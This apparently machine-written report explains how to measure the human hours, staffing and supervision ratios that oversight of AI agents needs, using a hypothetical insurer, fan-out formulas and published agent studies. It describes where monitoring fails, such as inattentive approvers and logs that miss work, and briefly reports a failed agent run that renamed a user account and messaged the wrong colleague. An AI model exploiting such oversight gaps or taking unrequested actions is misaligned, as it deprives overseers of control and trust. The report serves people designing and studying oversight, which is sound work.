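# Measuring what human oversight of AI systems costs, and whether it will be staffed

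## What human oversight costs and what must be counted

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people supervise the system and have the authority to change or stop what it does. Laws and company policies rely heavily on it. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems and to detect and address anomalies. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes human review as a premise that AI governance in general depends on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

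The demand for oversight has grown with AI agents, which use software tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. A chatbot's user reads one answer at a time, whereas an agent can take dozens of steps while its supervisor is doing something else. Somebody has to decide which of those steps a person will look at, for how long, and at whose expense. An *oversight scheme* is a stated arrangement for people to check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Its *oversight burden* is the human work it requires, measured in hours, people or money.

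### Where people enter

The usual phrase for human oversight, "human in the loop", covers very different jobs. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity, inspect the finished product or investigate an incident. Each job comes with different information and a different workload. For example, someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong figure in one of the commands that later carry it out. Five forms of oversight matter most when counting hours.

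**Approving single actions.** The agent stops before a step and waits for a person to decide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent that presents structured information to the person and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, works this way by default. The work grows with the number of actions, so designers usually require approval only for important steps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments as such steps. The term *consequential action* is slightly broader and covers any step that changes something outside the agent's own working notes, including an ordinary file edit.

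The count depends heavily on where a designer draws that line. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. It also found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One explanation Anthropic gives is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

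**Answering escalations.** Here the agent works alone until it, or a rule in the software around it, passes a decision to a person. The *escalation rate* is the share of an agent's actions that are passed to a person. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has argued for escalating only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. Escalations don't always concern safety. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped work, it did so to present a choice between approaches 35% of the time, to request missing credentials or access 12% of the time, and to get approval before an action 11% of the time. Anyone using an escalation rate from an agent's logs therefore first needs to know how much of it is ordinary requests for help.

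**Sampling finished work.** People review a share of the outputs afterwards. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors periodically read records of students' chats with an AI system and gave structured feedback on the system's answers. The organisation chooses the share, so it can set the amount of review work in advance. But by the time a reviewer finds an error, somebody may already have acted on it.

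**Investigating alarms** means finding out what happened after monitoring software flags a pattern. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists unusual behaviour and accumulating cost as typical triggers. Alarms arrive irregularly, and an investigation can take a long time, particularly where several agents work together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the record of a decision is then scattered across the agents' separate logs, so the investigator has to piece it together. Average caseload is a poor guide to the staffing this work needs, because somebody must also be free when an alarm comes.

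**Giving feedback for training.** People rate or correct outputs, and developers use those judgements to train or test the system. This work falls mainly on the developer, and much of it happens before any customer uses the product. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, names two practical obstacles to overseeing a system: the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour.

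Counting reviews misses some oversight work because that work produces no reviewed item. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they supervise coding agents. Besides watching agents run and reviewing the results, the developers set limits before giving any instruction and worked out plans with the agent. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, and all were frequent users. The interviews show that this preparatory work exists in that setting but include no estimate of its hours, which a designer would have to record separately.

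### A limited budget of human judgement

AI safety researchers have been concerned with the cost of human oversight for about a decade. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces this concern to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which defined "scalable oversight" as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models. In the paper's example, a user could judge an office-cleaning robot's work well by inspecting the room for a few hours. Nobody has time to do this for every training example, so training must rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

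Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the term's emphasis from the evaluator's time to the evaluator's competence in supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The older concern remained in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which cited limited resources and bandwidth and attributed some of evaluators' simple mistakes to limited time and attention. But *Comprehension Audits*, which concerns the code and experiments that automated AI research produces, reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

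### The capacity inequality

Naito's paper comes at the volume problem from another side, that of patent offices, courts and scientific journals that receive more and more AI-assisted submissions. Its starting point is one line:

V × L ≤ C

*V* is the number of items that need accountable review in a period. *L* is the reviewer time each item needs at the depth the institution requires. *C* is the *review capacity*, the reviewer time available in the same period at that depth. Substantive review of every item is possible only if *V* × *L* does not exceed *C*.

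Suppose 300 items arrive in a week and each needs 5 minutes of review, for a total of 25 hours. If the reviewers have 20 hours, the ratio C/(V × L), which Naito calls the coverage ratio, is 0.8. The team can leave 60 items unread, spend 4 minutes on each item instead of 5, or mix the two. Each option lowers the chance of catching an error.

The phrase "at the depth the institution requires" keeps *L* at 5 minutes however quickly the reviewers click, so the shortfall remains visible. Otherwise, any overloaded team could restore the balance by reading faster and reporting a smaller *L*.

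Naito divides *L* into three parts: triage, judgement and response. In triage, the reviewer identifies the type of statement (a fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation) and therefore which standard applies. In judgement, the reviewer applies that standard. Response is whatever work must follow, such as drafting a reasoned rejection or writing a software patch. A more accurate AI system tends to shorten judgement time, partly because reviewers who rarely find errors check less. In Naito's account, it does not shorten response time, since every accepted output still needs follow-up. Timing that ends when the reviewer clicks "approve" or "reject" will therefore underestimate *L* wherever the decision creates further work.

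The paper also shows that if the load V × L grows at a compound rate and capacity grows only by a fixed amount each year, load eventually exceeds capacity, whatever the initial slack. With load growing at 30% a year and capacity otherwise flat, doubling capacity postpones that date by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of the load works far better than adding reviewers.

Naito offers the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, since 25 hours of work will not fit into 20, but the values have not been calibrated, especially how long adequate review takes and how much careful review a person can do in a day. The growth argument applies only to fields where anyone may submit, so that the reviewing body cannot control *V*. A company that runs its own agents can control *V* by slowing them down or switching some off.

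### Burden, capacity and the review that takes place

Burden, capacity and the review that takes place need separate evidence, though they are easily confused. The burden is V × L, the hours the work would take if people carried out the scheme as written. Estimating it requires the scheme's rules, the agents' logs and timed reviews. Staff rosters and working hours are the evidence for capacity, *C*. Records of the review that took place show how many items people examined last month and how thoroughly.

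Two AI systems with similar accuracy can need quite different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports results from READY, a way of measuring oversight cost, for two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would not have known that the first needed about a third more review.

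Ample capacity does not guarantee careful review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight," partly because people who face repeated approval prompts stop paying close attention to them. Published figures seldom separate capacity, burden and depth. Anthropic found that 73% of the tool calls in its sample appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, but this figure does not include the time people spent, so it measures neither the burden of review nor its depth. Anthropic's own model made the classifications, and some customers may check the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The figure could therefore overstate or understate how much people examined.

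### When a scheme is staffed

A scheme is *staffed* when it meets all three of these conditions: its reviewers are in post, they review the promised share of the work, and they review it in the promised depth.

The easiest thing to measure is whether the posts are filled. An inspector compares the number of reviewers the scheme requires with the number on the roster who are assigned to this work. The next easiest is *review coverage*, the share of outputs or actions that at least one person examines. The inspector compares the achieved share with the promised one, which may be 100% of payments or 5% of finished letters. The hardest is *review depth*, how thoroughly people examine an item. The available evidence for it is the time they spend, the comments they make and the planted errors they catch.

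Reid and colleagues, writing for the Australian government, list signs that an organisation can track during operation: the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, the time a reviewer spends on each item, the escalation rate, how often reviewers overrule the agent, and the detection rate for seeded errors (known faults that testers add to the queue). The signs work best in combination. A queue that keeps getting older suggests too little capacity. A short queue with rising approvals per hour may look healthier but be worse if reviewers have kept up by reading less.

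Of these, seeded errors give the most direct evidence of how thoroughly reviewers check. Time on screen shows only that a window was open. Reviewers' own impressions are weaker still. In a controlled study that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them. However, seeded errors test reviewers only on the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

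Reid and colleagues also recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk level and period. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This rule settles in advance how the organisation will respond when the inequality fails. If a scheme promises "appropriate human oversight" without giving figures, an inspector has nothing to compare, and nobody can establish whether the scheme is staffed.

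### Four measures and one example

Four measures quantify these ideas. *Reviewer hours per AI action* is reviewing time divided by the number of actions the agents take. The *supervision ratio* is the number of agents or machines per human supervisor. A related figure, *fan-out*, is an estimate of how many machines one person can attend to, based on how often each needs attention and for how long. The third measure is the price and supply of expert feedback, meaning what a qualified person's judgement costs and how many such people developers can find. Its unit is the *expert feedback label*, one such judgement on an AI output for use in training or testing. The fourth is *verification time*, the time a person needs to decide whether an output is acceptable, which a designer can compare with the time needed to produce that output.

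A hypothetical insurer illustrates these measures. It uses AI agents to handle claims, and their consequential actions include paying policyholders, sending letters and changing claim records. A tenth of these actions go to a human reviewer for a decision.

| Input | Value | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Claims agents running | 50 | V |
| Length of the agents' day | 8 hours | V |
| Consequential actions per agent per hour | 20 | V |
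| Escalation rate | 10% | V |
| Reviewer time per review | 4 minutes | L |
| Share of a shift the reviewer is at the desk | 75% | C |
| Share of working days the reviewer is present | 80% | C |
| Cost of a reviewer | €45 per paid hour | price of C |

The 4 minutes is the time a review needs at the depth the insurer requires, including any follow-up, and it stays the same even if a reviewer finishes in one minute. The 75% allows for breaks, meetings and other duties during a shift, and the 80% allows for leave, illness and training days. Each paid hour costs the insurer €45, including any time the reviewer spends away from the desk.

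## Counting reviewer hours per AI action

The insurer's 50 agents each take 20 consequential actions an hour for 8 hours, or 8,000 actions a day. A tenth of these, 800, go to a reviewer. At 4 minutes each, the reviews take 53.3 hours, an average of 24 seconds for each of the 8,000 actions. At €45 an hour, a day's reviewing costs €2,400, which is €3 per review and €0.30 per action.

The general formula has one more term:

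H = N × e × t + W

*H* is the hours of human work in a period, *N* is the number of actions, *e* is the share of actions that reach a person, and *t* is the average time a review takes at the required depth. *W* is the time spent on oversight work outside individual reviews, such as writing the rules for what to escalate. Dividing *H* by *N* gives the reviewer hours per action, e × t + W/N. In Naito's inequality, N × e is *V* and *t* is *L*.

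The insurer's 53.3 hours exclude *W*, so they count only review time. Working out how many reviewers the insurer needs also means allowing for leave and for escalations that arrive in bunches.

Doubling the escalation rate to 20% doubles the total review time and cost, but not the price of a single review. Reviewers then have 1,600 items a day, which take 106.7 hours and cost €4,800, or 48 seconds and €0.60 per action. This assumes that the additional reviews also take 4 minutes each. If the insurer had lowered its threshold and the extra 800 cases were easy enough to review in 2 minutes each, the total would be 80 hours. Doubling the number of agents instead of the escalation rate also brings the total to 106.7 hours, but the time per action stays at 24 seconds. Judging a team's workload from a per-action figure therefore requires knowing the number of actions.

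### Choosing the unit

The insurer could count tool calls, consequential actions or finished claims. Suppose its agents make ten tool calls for each consequential action, and a claim takes five consequential actions. The same 53.3 hours then look like this:

| Unit | Units per day | Share with a review | Reviewer time per unit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 80,000 | 1% | 2.4 seconds | €0.03 |
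| Consequential action | 8,000 | 10% | 24 seconds | €0.30 |
| Finished claim | 1,600 | about 41% | 2 minutes | €1.50 |

The 41% is 1 − 0.9⁵, the chance that a claim contains at least one escalation if escalations fall on actions at random. If they cluster on difficult claims, the share is lower. Both the 1% and the 41% are accurate, so a salesman could quote the first to make the system sound nearly autonomous, and a compliance officer could quote the second to a regulator.

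Tool calls are the easiest unit to count, because software logs every one, but they vary widely in importance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a failed run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the agent. It renamed a user account in the company chat and sent a message to the wrong colleague. An average over all 98 actions would hide the two that a supervisor needed to see.

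Errors can also inflate the operation count. The same paper notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If a person spends 4 minutes reviewing the finished task in either case, reviewer time per operation drops from 12 seconds to 3, even though the agent has got worse.

Coding tools often report figures per session, meaning one continuous stretch of work between a person and an agent. Sessions have no fixed length, so a per-session figure can change simply because people start leaving sessions open longer.

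Consequential actions are the natural unit when people approve individual steps, because those are the steps someone might want to stop. Finished tasks are a better unit for budgeting. An insurer, for example, knows how many claims it expects next year but not how many tool calls. The definition should also settle unclear cases in advance, such as whether a batch of 200 payments counts as one action or 200.

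### Estimating the share that reaches a person

Once agents are running, their logs show how many actions went to a person. A designer who must budget before launch needs an estimate, and the agent's accuracy alone isn't enough to produce one. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases. In each case the system searched a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence as a percentage. Answers at or above a confidence threshold went through unreviewed, and the rest counted as sent to a person. The study used half the cases to find the threshold for each system that needed the least review while beating the reliability target by five percentage points, then tested that threshold on the other half.

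Of the two systems compared earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and needed review of 39.2% of cases, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate and needed review of 29.6%. At 4 minutes per review, 1,000 cases would require 26.1 reviewer hours with GPT-5.4 and 19.7 with Claude Sonnet 5.

Chatrath and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model's stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet 5 had stated higher confidence in the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.4. A system that can identify its doubtful answers can send only those to a person. Because GPT-5.4 was worse at this, its reviewers had to read more correct answers to find the incorrect ones.

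The reliability of the whole arrangement is a weighted average of the AI's accuracy on unreviewed cases and people's accuracy on the rest. For Sonnet 5, 70.4% of cases went through unreviewed, about 84% of them correctly, and people handled the other 29.6%, for an estimated reliability of 85.6%. The weak point in this estimate is reviewer accuracy, which the researchers assumed to be 90% and did not measure. Under that assumption, no system could exceed 90% reliability. Both systems would still have qualified with less accurate reviewers. At the same review rates, Sonnet 5 would have qualified with reviewers who were right 67.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 with reviewers who were right 80.5% of the time.

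The exact size of the gap is less certain. Some systems report confidence at only a few levels, so the lowest threshold that meets the target may far exceed it. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had identical accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets. READY also gives only the share of cases to review, not the review time, so a designer still has to supply *t*.

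Measurements of reviewer accuracy are scarce elsewhere too. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which also sets thresholds for review, assumes that reviewers are always right. It explains that working systems with human review are typically proprietary and that their owners rarely release audited data. An organisation will probably have to test its own reviewers, by seeding errors or having some cases reviewed twice.

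Surveys of current practice don't fill the gap. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), the study of 86 deployed systems mentioned at the start, found that human evaluation was the most common evaluation method, ahead of using another AI model as the judge. It was somewhat more common among deployed agents than in a wider sample that included prototypes and research systems, so human checking evidently continues after deployment. But a team can rely on human evaluation by testing an agent thoroughly before release and then reviewing one case in a thousand. The study's 74% figure is the share of systems that relied primarily on human evaluation, so it can't be used as *e* in the formula.

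### Timing the reviews

An organisation can time its reviews using system logs, reviewers' diaries, or direct observation.

Logs are cheap to collect and cover every review. The clock usually runs from when a reviewer opens an item until the decision, so it includes any break taken while the item is open. If one in 20 of the insurer's reviews stayed open through a 30-minute break, the logs would show 73.3 hours instead of 53.3, and 5.5 minutes per review instead of 4. A rule that stops the clock after two minutes without a keystroke removes these breaks, but also the time a careful reviewer spends reading a long medical report. Logs also miss work away from the screen, such as a phone call to the policyholder.

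An agent's logs are an even worse guide, because they record when the agent was waiting and not what the person was doing. In autumn 2026 Anthropic published figures on how its staff work with agents. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*, the agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports the figure as 80% of session delays, which would be less time. Both versions measure how long agents sit idle. Somebody with six sessions open for an hour, each waiting 80% of the time, would generate 4.8 hours of logged waiting.

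Diaries record the phone calls and the meetings, but they measure short tasks poorly because few people will note the start and end of 800 four-minute reviews. If the insurer's reviewers rounded each review up to five minutes, the diaries would overstate the day's work by 13.3 hours.

An observer can see whether a reviewer is reading, talking to a colleague or idle. Observation is expensive, though, so samples are small and may miss the rare case that takes an hour. People may also check more carefully while somebody is watching.

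A sensible arrangement uses logs to count the reviews, a few days of observation to correct the logged times, and diaries to record the work between reviews. The average time per review must be the mean. If nine reviews take 2 minutes each and a tenth takes 22, the mean is 4 minutes and the median is 2, so a manager who budgeted with the median would provide half the hours needed.

Even perfectly accurate timing measures only the review people do now. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Those reviews would have short times, so before using the times for *t*, a designer should check how many seeded errors the reviewers catch at that speed.

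### From approving to watching

The formula is easiest to apply when people approve actions one at a time, but there is evidence that experienced users of coding agents move away from doing so. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic could examine each of the tool calls described earlier only in isolation. Those calls came from customers who build their own agents on its models. With Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions.

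Anthropic used its model Claude to classify whether a person was involved in each call, and staff checked classifications by hand. Those that found no human involvement were nearly always correct, but some that found a person were wrong. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. Because it sampled individual calls, agents that make many calls count more heavily in the estimates than agents that make few.

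Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of its turns (stretches of uninterrupted work), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

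Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Users must approve each action by default, so some of the change may be people adjusting the product to their taste, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell nearly 40% between August and December 2025, from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Total interventions would not have fallen if staff ran 64% more sessions, and the study doesn't give the minutes per intervention, so the effect on total hours is unknown.

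Anthropic concludes from these patterns that rules requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits," and that regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor effectively and intervene. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's point about inattention to repeated approval prompts supports only the first claim.

Their other point, that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, applies equally to someone watching a screen. Inc. Russia, a business news site, quotes a similar warning from a professor of management information systems at Drexel University. An AI system may work reliably for so many months that its supervisor learns that checking hardly ever changes the result. The organisation still expects the supervisor to notice when the system fails and to answer for the failure.

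A watcher may also notice an error too late, or notice it and still not repair the damage. In the 95 failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyses, the original error typically entered about 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom came much later. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response in any of them removed the damage to the agent's state or surroundings. An AI model annotated the runs, and because all of them failed, they can't show how often a timely intervention rescues a run.

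The disagreement is largely about whether a mistake can be undone after someone notices it. Software is a favourable case because developers can test and compare code before releasing it. Anthropic itself expects the shift to be slower where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it. An insurer can correct a claim record the next morning, but it may never recover a payment. One compromise is to require approval for irreversible steps and monitor the rest. This takes less review time than approving everything, but still a substantial amount. If 0.8% of the insurer's 80,000 daily tool calls were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, they would need 640 approvals a day, or 42.7 hours of review.

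### Work that review counts miss

A supervisor who switches on automatic approval and watches the agent produces no reviews to count. The logged escalation rate falls, perhaps to zero, even though the supervisor is as busy as before. The time spent watching belongs in *W*, along with the time that Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers spend setting limits and planning.

Anthropic's autumn figures suggest this work is growing. Business Today reports that "meta-work" (setting up, directing and supervising AI systems) rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. By August 2026, the agents that individual employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Inc. Russia reports the same study's estimate that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce.

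The half-day figure assumes that employees read everything, and nothing suggests that they do. The 22% is a share of sessions, which may be longer or shorter than average, and it includes giving instructions as well as checking results. The staff also work for the company that makes the agents, so they are probably further along in using them than most people. Still, a count of approvals would miss a good part of what these employees do.

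In September 2026, Anthropic proposed that AI companies disclose how much agent activity they monitor, how much time passes before it is reviewed and how often it is flagged, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. These disclosures would not show how many hours reviewers work. A company could shorten the time until review by hiring more reviewers or by having the same ones read faster.

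To estimate *W*, a designer can ask everyone who works on the scheme to keep a diary for a week or two, including the engineers who maintain the escalation rules and the managers who handle incidents. The insurer's figure of 75% for time at the desk already allows for reviewers' meetings and other duties, so including those hours in *W* would count them twice. The 4 hours a day that an engineer spends on escalation rules and alarms should be included, because no other input covers them. They add 1.8 seconds per action, for a total of 25.8 seconds.

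The addition is small in a large claims operation, but *W* may be nearly the whole burden for a developer who runs a few agents with automatic approval switched on.

### The EU's price for human oversight

While preparing the AI Act, the European Commission ordered a study of what the Act's requirements would cost businesses. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that human oversight would cost €7,764. This consists of €6,400 a year for a tenth of a data scientist's time, €500 for software, and €864 for 27 hours of staff time on hiring, software upgrades and training.

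At the study's wage of €32 an hour, €6,400 pays for 200 hours a year. The insurer's reviewers would use up those hours before the end of the fourth day.

Stakeholders told the researchers that €32 was too low, but the researchers kept it as an average for the whole EU. The wage is a smaller problem than the number of hours. At the insurer's €45, the same 200 hours would cost €9,000, about 40% more than at €32. The number of hours could be wrong by a factor of 50 or more, because it depends on the system's price rather than on how many decisions people must check. The €7,764 applies to one "AI unit", defined as €170,000 worth of AI, so a system costing twice as much gets 400 hours. If the insurer's agents work 250 days a year, they generate about 13,300 hours of review. The study's method would allow for that many only if the system were worth more than €11 million.

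Renda and colleagues acknowledged that the requirement did not fit their standard cost tables, and they listed as unknown what kind of oversight would count as meaningful. They used a single average to cover examples ranging from a person validating every output before it takes effect to a stop button in a driverless car. They also chose not to separate developers from the organisations that use AI, although a developer builds the stop button once and the user's staff review cases every day for as long as the system runs.

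A tenth of a post may be a reasonable allowance for someone monitoring a quiet system, and the study needed only an average to multiply across the European market. But that figure is not a sound basis for staffing a scheme in which people decide individual cases, because the study's method would allot a €170,000 system 200 hours a year whether it sent a reviewer ten cases a day or a thousand.

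## Counting agents per human supervisor

Managers often plan supervision by deciding how many agents each person will look after. At the insurer, each agent escalates two actions an hour. Each action takes 4 minutes to review, so an agent needs 8 minutes of review an hour, and one reviewer can cover at most 7.5 agents.

Robotics researchers call this number *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced it in 2003 as a way of measuring how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military robot swarms, gives the formula as:

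Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the person spends on the robot when it needs attention. Dividing the sum of *NT* and *IT* by *IT* gives the number of robots the person can attend to before the first one needs attention again.

Each of the insurer's agents needs a reviewer for 4 minutes in every 30. Neglect time is therefore 26 minutes, and fan-out is (26 + 4) / 4, or 7.5. The 50 agents need 50 / 7.5, or 6.67, people at desks. Dividing the day's 53.3 reviewer hours by 8 gives the same answer, because fan-out expresses the same workload per machine.

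*Fan-out*, a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood, uses a slightly different formula, dividing *activity time* by interaction time. The two formulas agree if activity time runs from the start of one interaction to the start of the next. If a designer measures it from the end of the interaction instead, the result is exactly one machine too low. With that error, the insurer would get 6.5 agents per person instead of 7.5 and would plan for 7.7 people.

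### What the formula assumes

The fan-out calculation treats all agents as alike. Suppose half of the insurer's agents handled simple claims and escalated once an hour, while the other half escalated three times an hour. Their fan-outs would be 15 and 5. A manager who averaged these would get 10 and assign five people to the 50 agents. But the 25 agents on simple claims need 1.67 people and the other 25 need 5, so the total is still 6.67. For a mixed group, adding up the minutes of supervision each agent needs is safer than averaging fan-outs.

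The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch from one machine to another. A reviewer who moves from a burst pipe to a car accident must first work out what the new claim is about. If this took an extra minute, interaction time would be 5 minutes, fan-out would drop to 6, and the insurer would need 8.33 people at desks. A designer can include switching time in *IT* if someone has measured it.

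Neglect time is harder to measure, because it depends on what counts as acceptable performance. The insurer's 26 minutes is the gap between escalations, which equals the neglect time only if the agents escalate everything that needs a person. If the insurer changed its rule so that agents escalated 5% of actions instead of 10%, fan-out would double to 15, even if the agents made just as many mistakes. A rising supervision ratio can therefore mean that the agents have improved or that the insurer has become less strict.

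Finally, the formula assumes that each request arrives just as the reviewer finishes the last one. Real requests overlap, and a person supervising exactly 7.5 agents has no spare time to catch up.

### Experiments with robots and drones

Olsen and Wood tested fan-out on a search task in which users assigned goals to simulated robots. According to Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, the results levelled off at about eight robots, with diminishing returns beyond that. Olsen and Wood suspected that this plateau depended heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots.

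Other tasks have produced very different numbers. *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out of 2.30 for a simulated search-and-rescue task when the robot could make its own plans, and 1.66 when it could not. A fan-out of 1.66 means that each robot takes up about 60% of a person's attention, so one person could not properly supervise two.

At the other extreme, Becker and colleagues ran an online game in which players steered swarms of up to 500 simulated robots. Players pushed an object through a maze fastest with about 130 robots. They could steer that many because each command went to every robot. In another of the game's tasks, players did better when the screen showed only the swarm's average position and spread than when it showed every robot, but that display would hide a single robot that had gone astray. Similarly, a reviewer who approves 200 insurance payments as one batch can handle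 more payments but gives up the chance to examine each one.

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, used the formula to design an experiment testing whether people could supervise the number of machines the formula suggested. Pilots supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings in a miniature city, which they saw through a mixed-reality headset. The drones flew themselves, but pilots had to launch them after charging, take over when one lost its GPS signal, and sometimes change their routes.

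In trial sessions, launching a drone took about 5 seconds of attention, taking over manually took 38, and changing a route took 51. The average, weighted by how often each was needed, was 24.8 seconds. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, which gave a fan-out of 10.6. Xu and colleagues therefore chose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, and six experienced pilots supervised each fleet size for seven minutes.

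To find out how much the pilots knew about their drones, the researchers paused the simulation three times in each session, hid the display and asked questions. For example, pilots had to say how many drones had stopped working automatically and why. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1 against the simulator's records.

| Drones | Share of pilot's time needed, by the formula | Awareness of drone status | Points inspected per drone | Workload rating out of 10 |
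|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 0.86 | 39.6 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.63 | 38.2 | 5.83 |
| 15 | 142% | 0.61 | 32.1 | 6.33 |

Fifteen drones inspected the most points, about 480 in total, compared with about 380 for ten drones and about 200 for five. But pilots' awareness of the drones' condition had already dropped sharply at ten drones, when the pilots still had a little time to spare according to the formula. With 15, some pilots stopped trying to improve the drones' routes and mostly responded to alerts. A company that chose its supervision ratio by output alone could easily pick one at which supervisors no longer know which machines are in trouble.

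Six pilots are too few to locate the limit precisely, and their scores varied widely. Seven minutes is also much shorter than a shift. Xu and colleagues regard 10.6 drones as an upper bound, because communication delays and poor video would slow interventions outside a simulator. They consider five to ten the practical range.

### Average load and simultaneous requests

Fan-out concerns average demands on the supervisor's attention. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) distinguishes research on these averages from research on simultaneous demands, which create bottlenecks even when the average is low.

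An operator may need to spend much less time helping a robot than the robot spends running. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on tasks such as fitting a disk over a rod. The robot practised by alternately doing and undoing the task, so it usually reset the equipment itself. When a reset failed, an operator restored the scene. This took the operator 21 seconds during 2,472 seconds of robot operation in the disk task, and 42 seconds during 1,365 seconds in a task with a test tube.

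Qiao and colleagues then multiplied each share by ten to estimate how busy one operator would be with ten robots. The results ranged from 8.5% for the disk to 30.8% for the test tube. The team did not run ten robots, so the estimate assumes that each would behave like the one they tested. They also caution that the averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times."

If each of ten test-tube robots needs help 3.1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two will need help at once about 3.6% of the time, or roughly two minutes in every hour. This overlap hardly matters for robots that can safely stand still.

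The doubtful assumption is that agents need help independently of one another. Robots in one room share lighting, a network and software, so a single fault could stop all ten. If the operator needed 42 seconds to restore each one, the last would wait more than six minutes, although the operator's average load over the day might barely change. Likewise, if a payment system failed and all 50 of the insurer's agents escalated at once, seven reviewers would need almost half an hour to deal with them. The 6.67 people calculated from fan-out are therefore a minimum, and the insurer has to add staff to keep waiting times acceptable.

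### Waymo's 70 remote assistants

Driverless taxis are the best-documented case of a few people supporting many machines in ordinary use. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. When a vehicle's software requests help, an assistant offers information or advice, which the software can use or reject. Assistants do not watch vehicles continuously.

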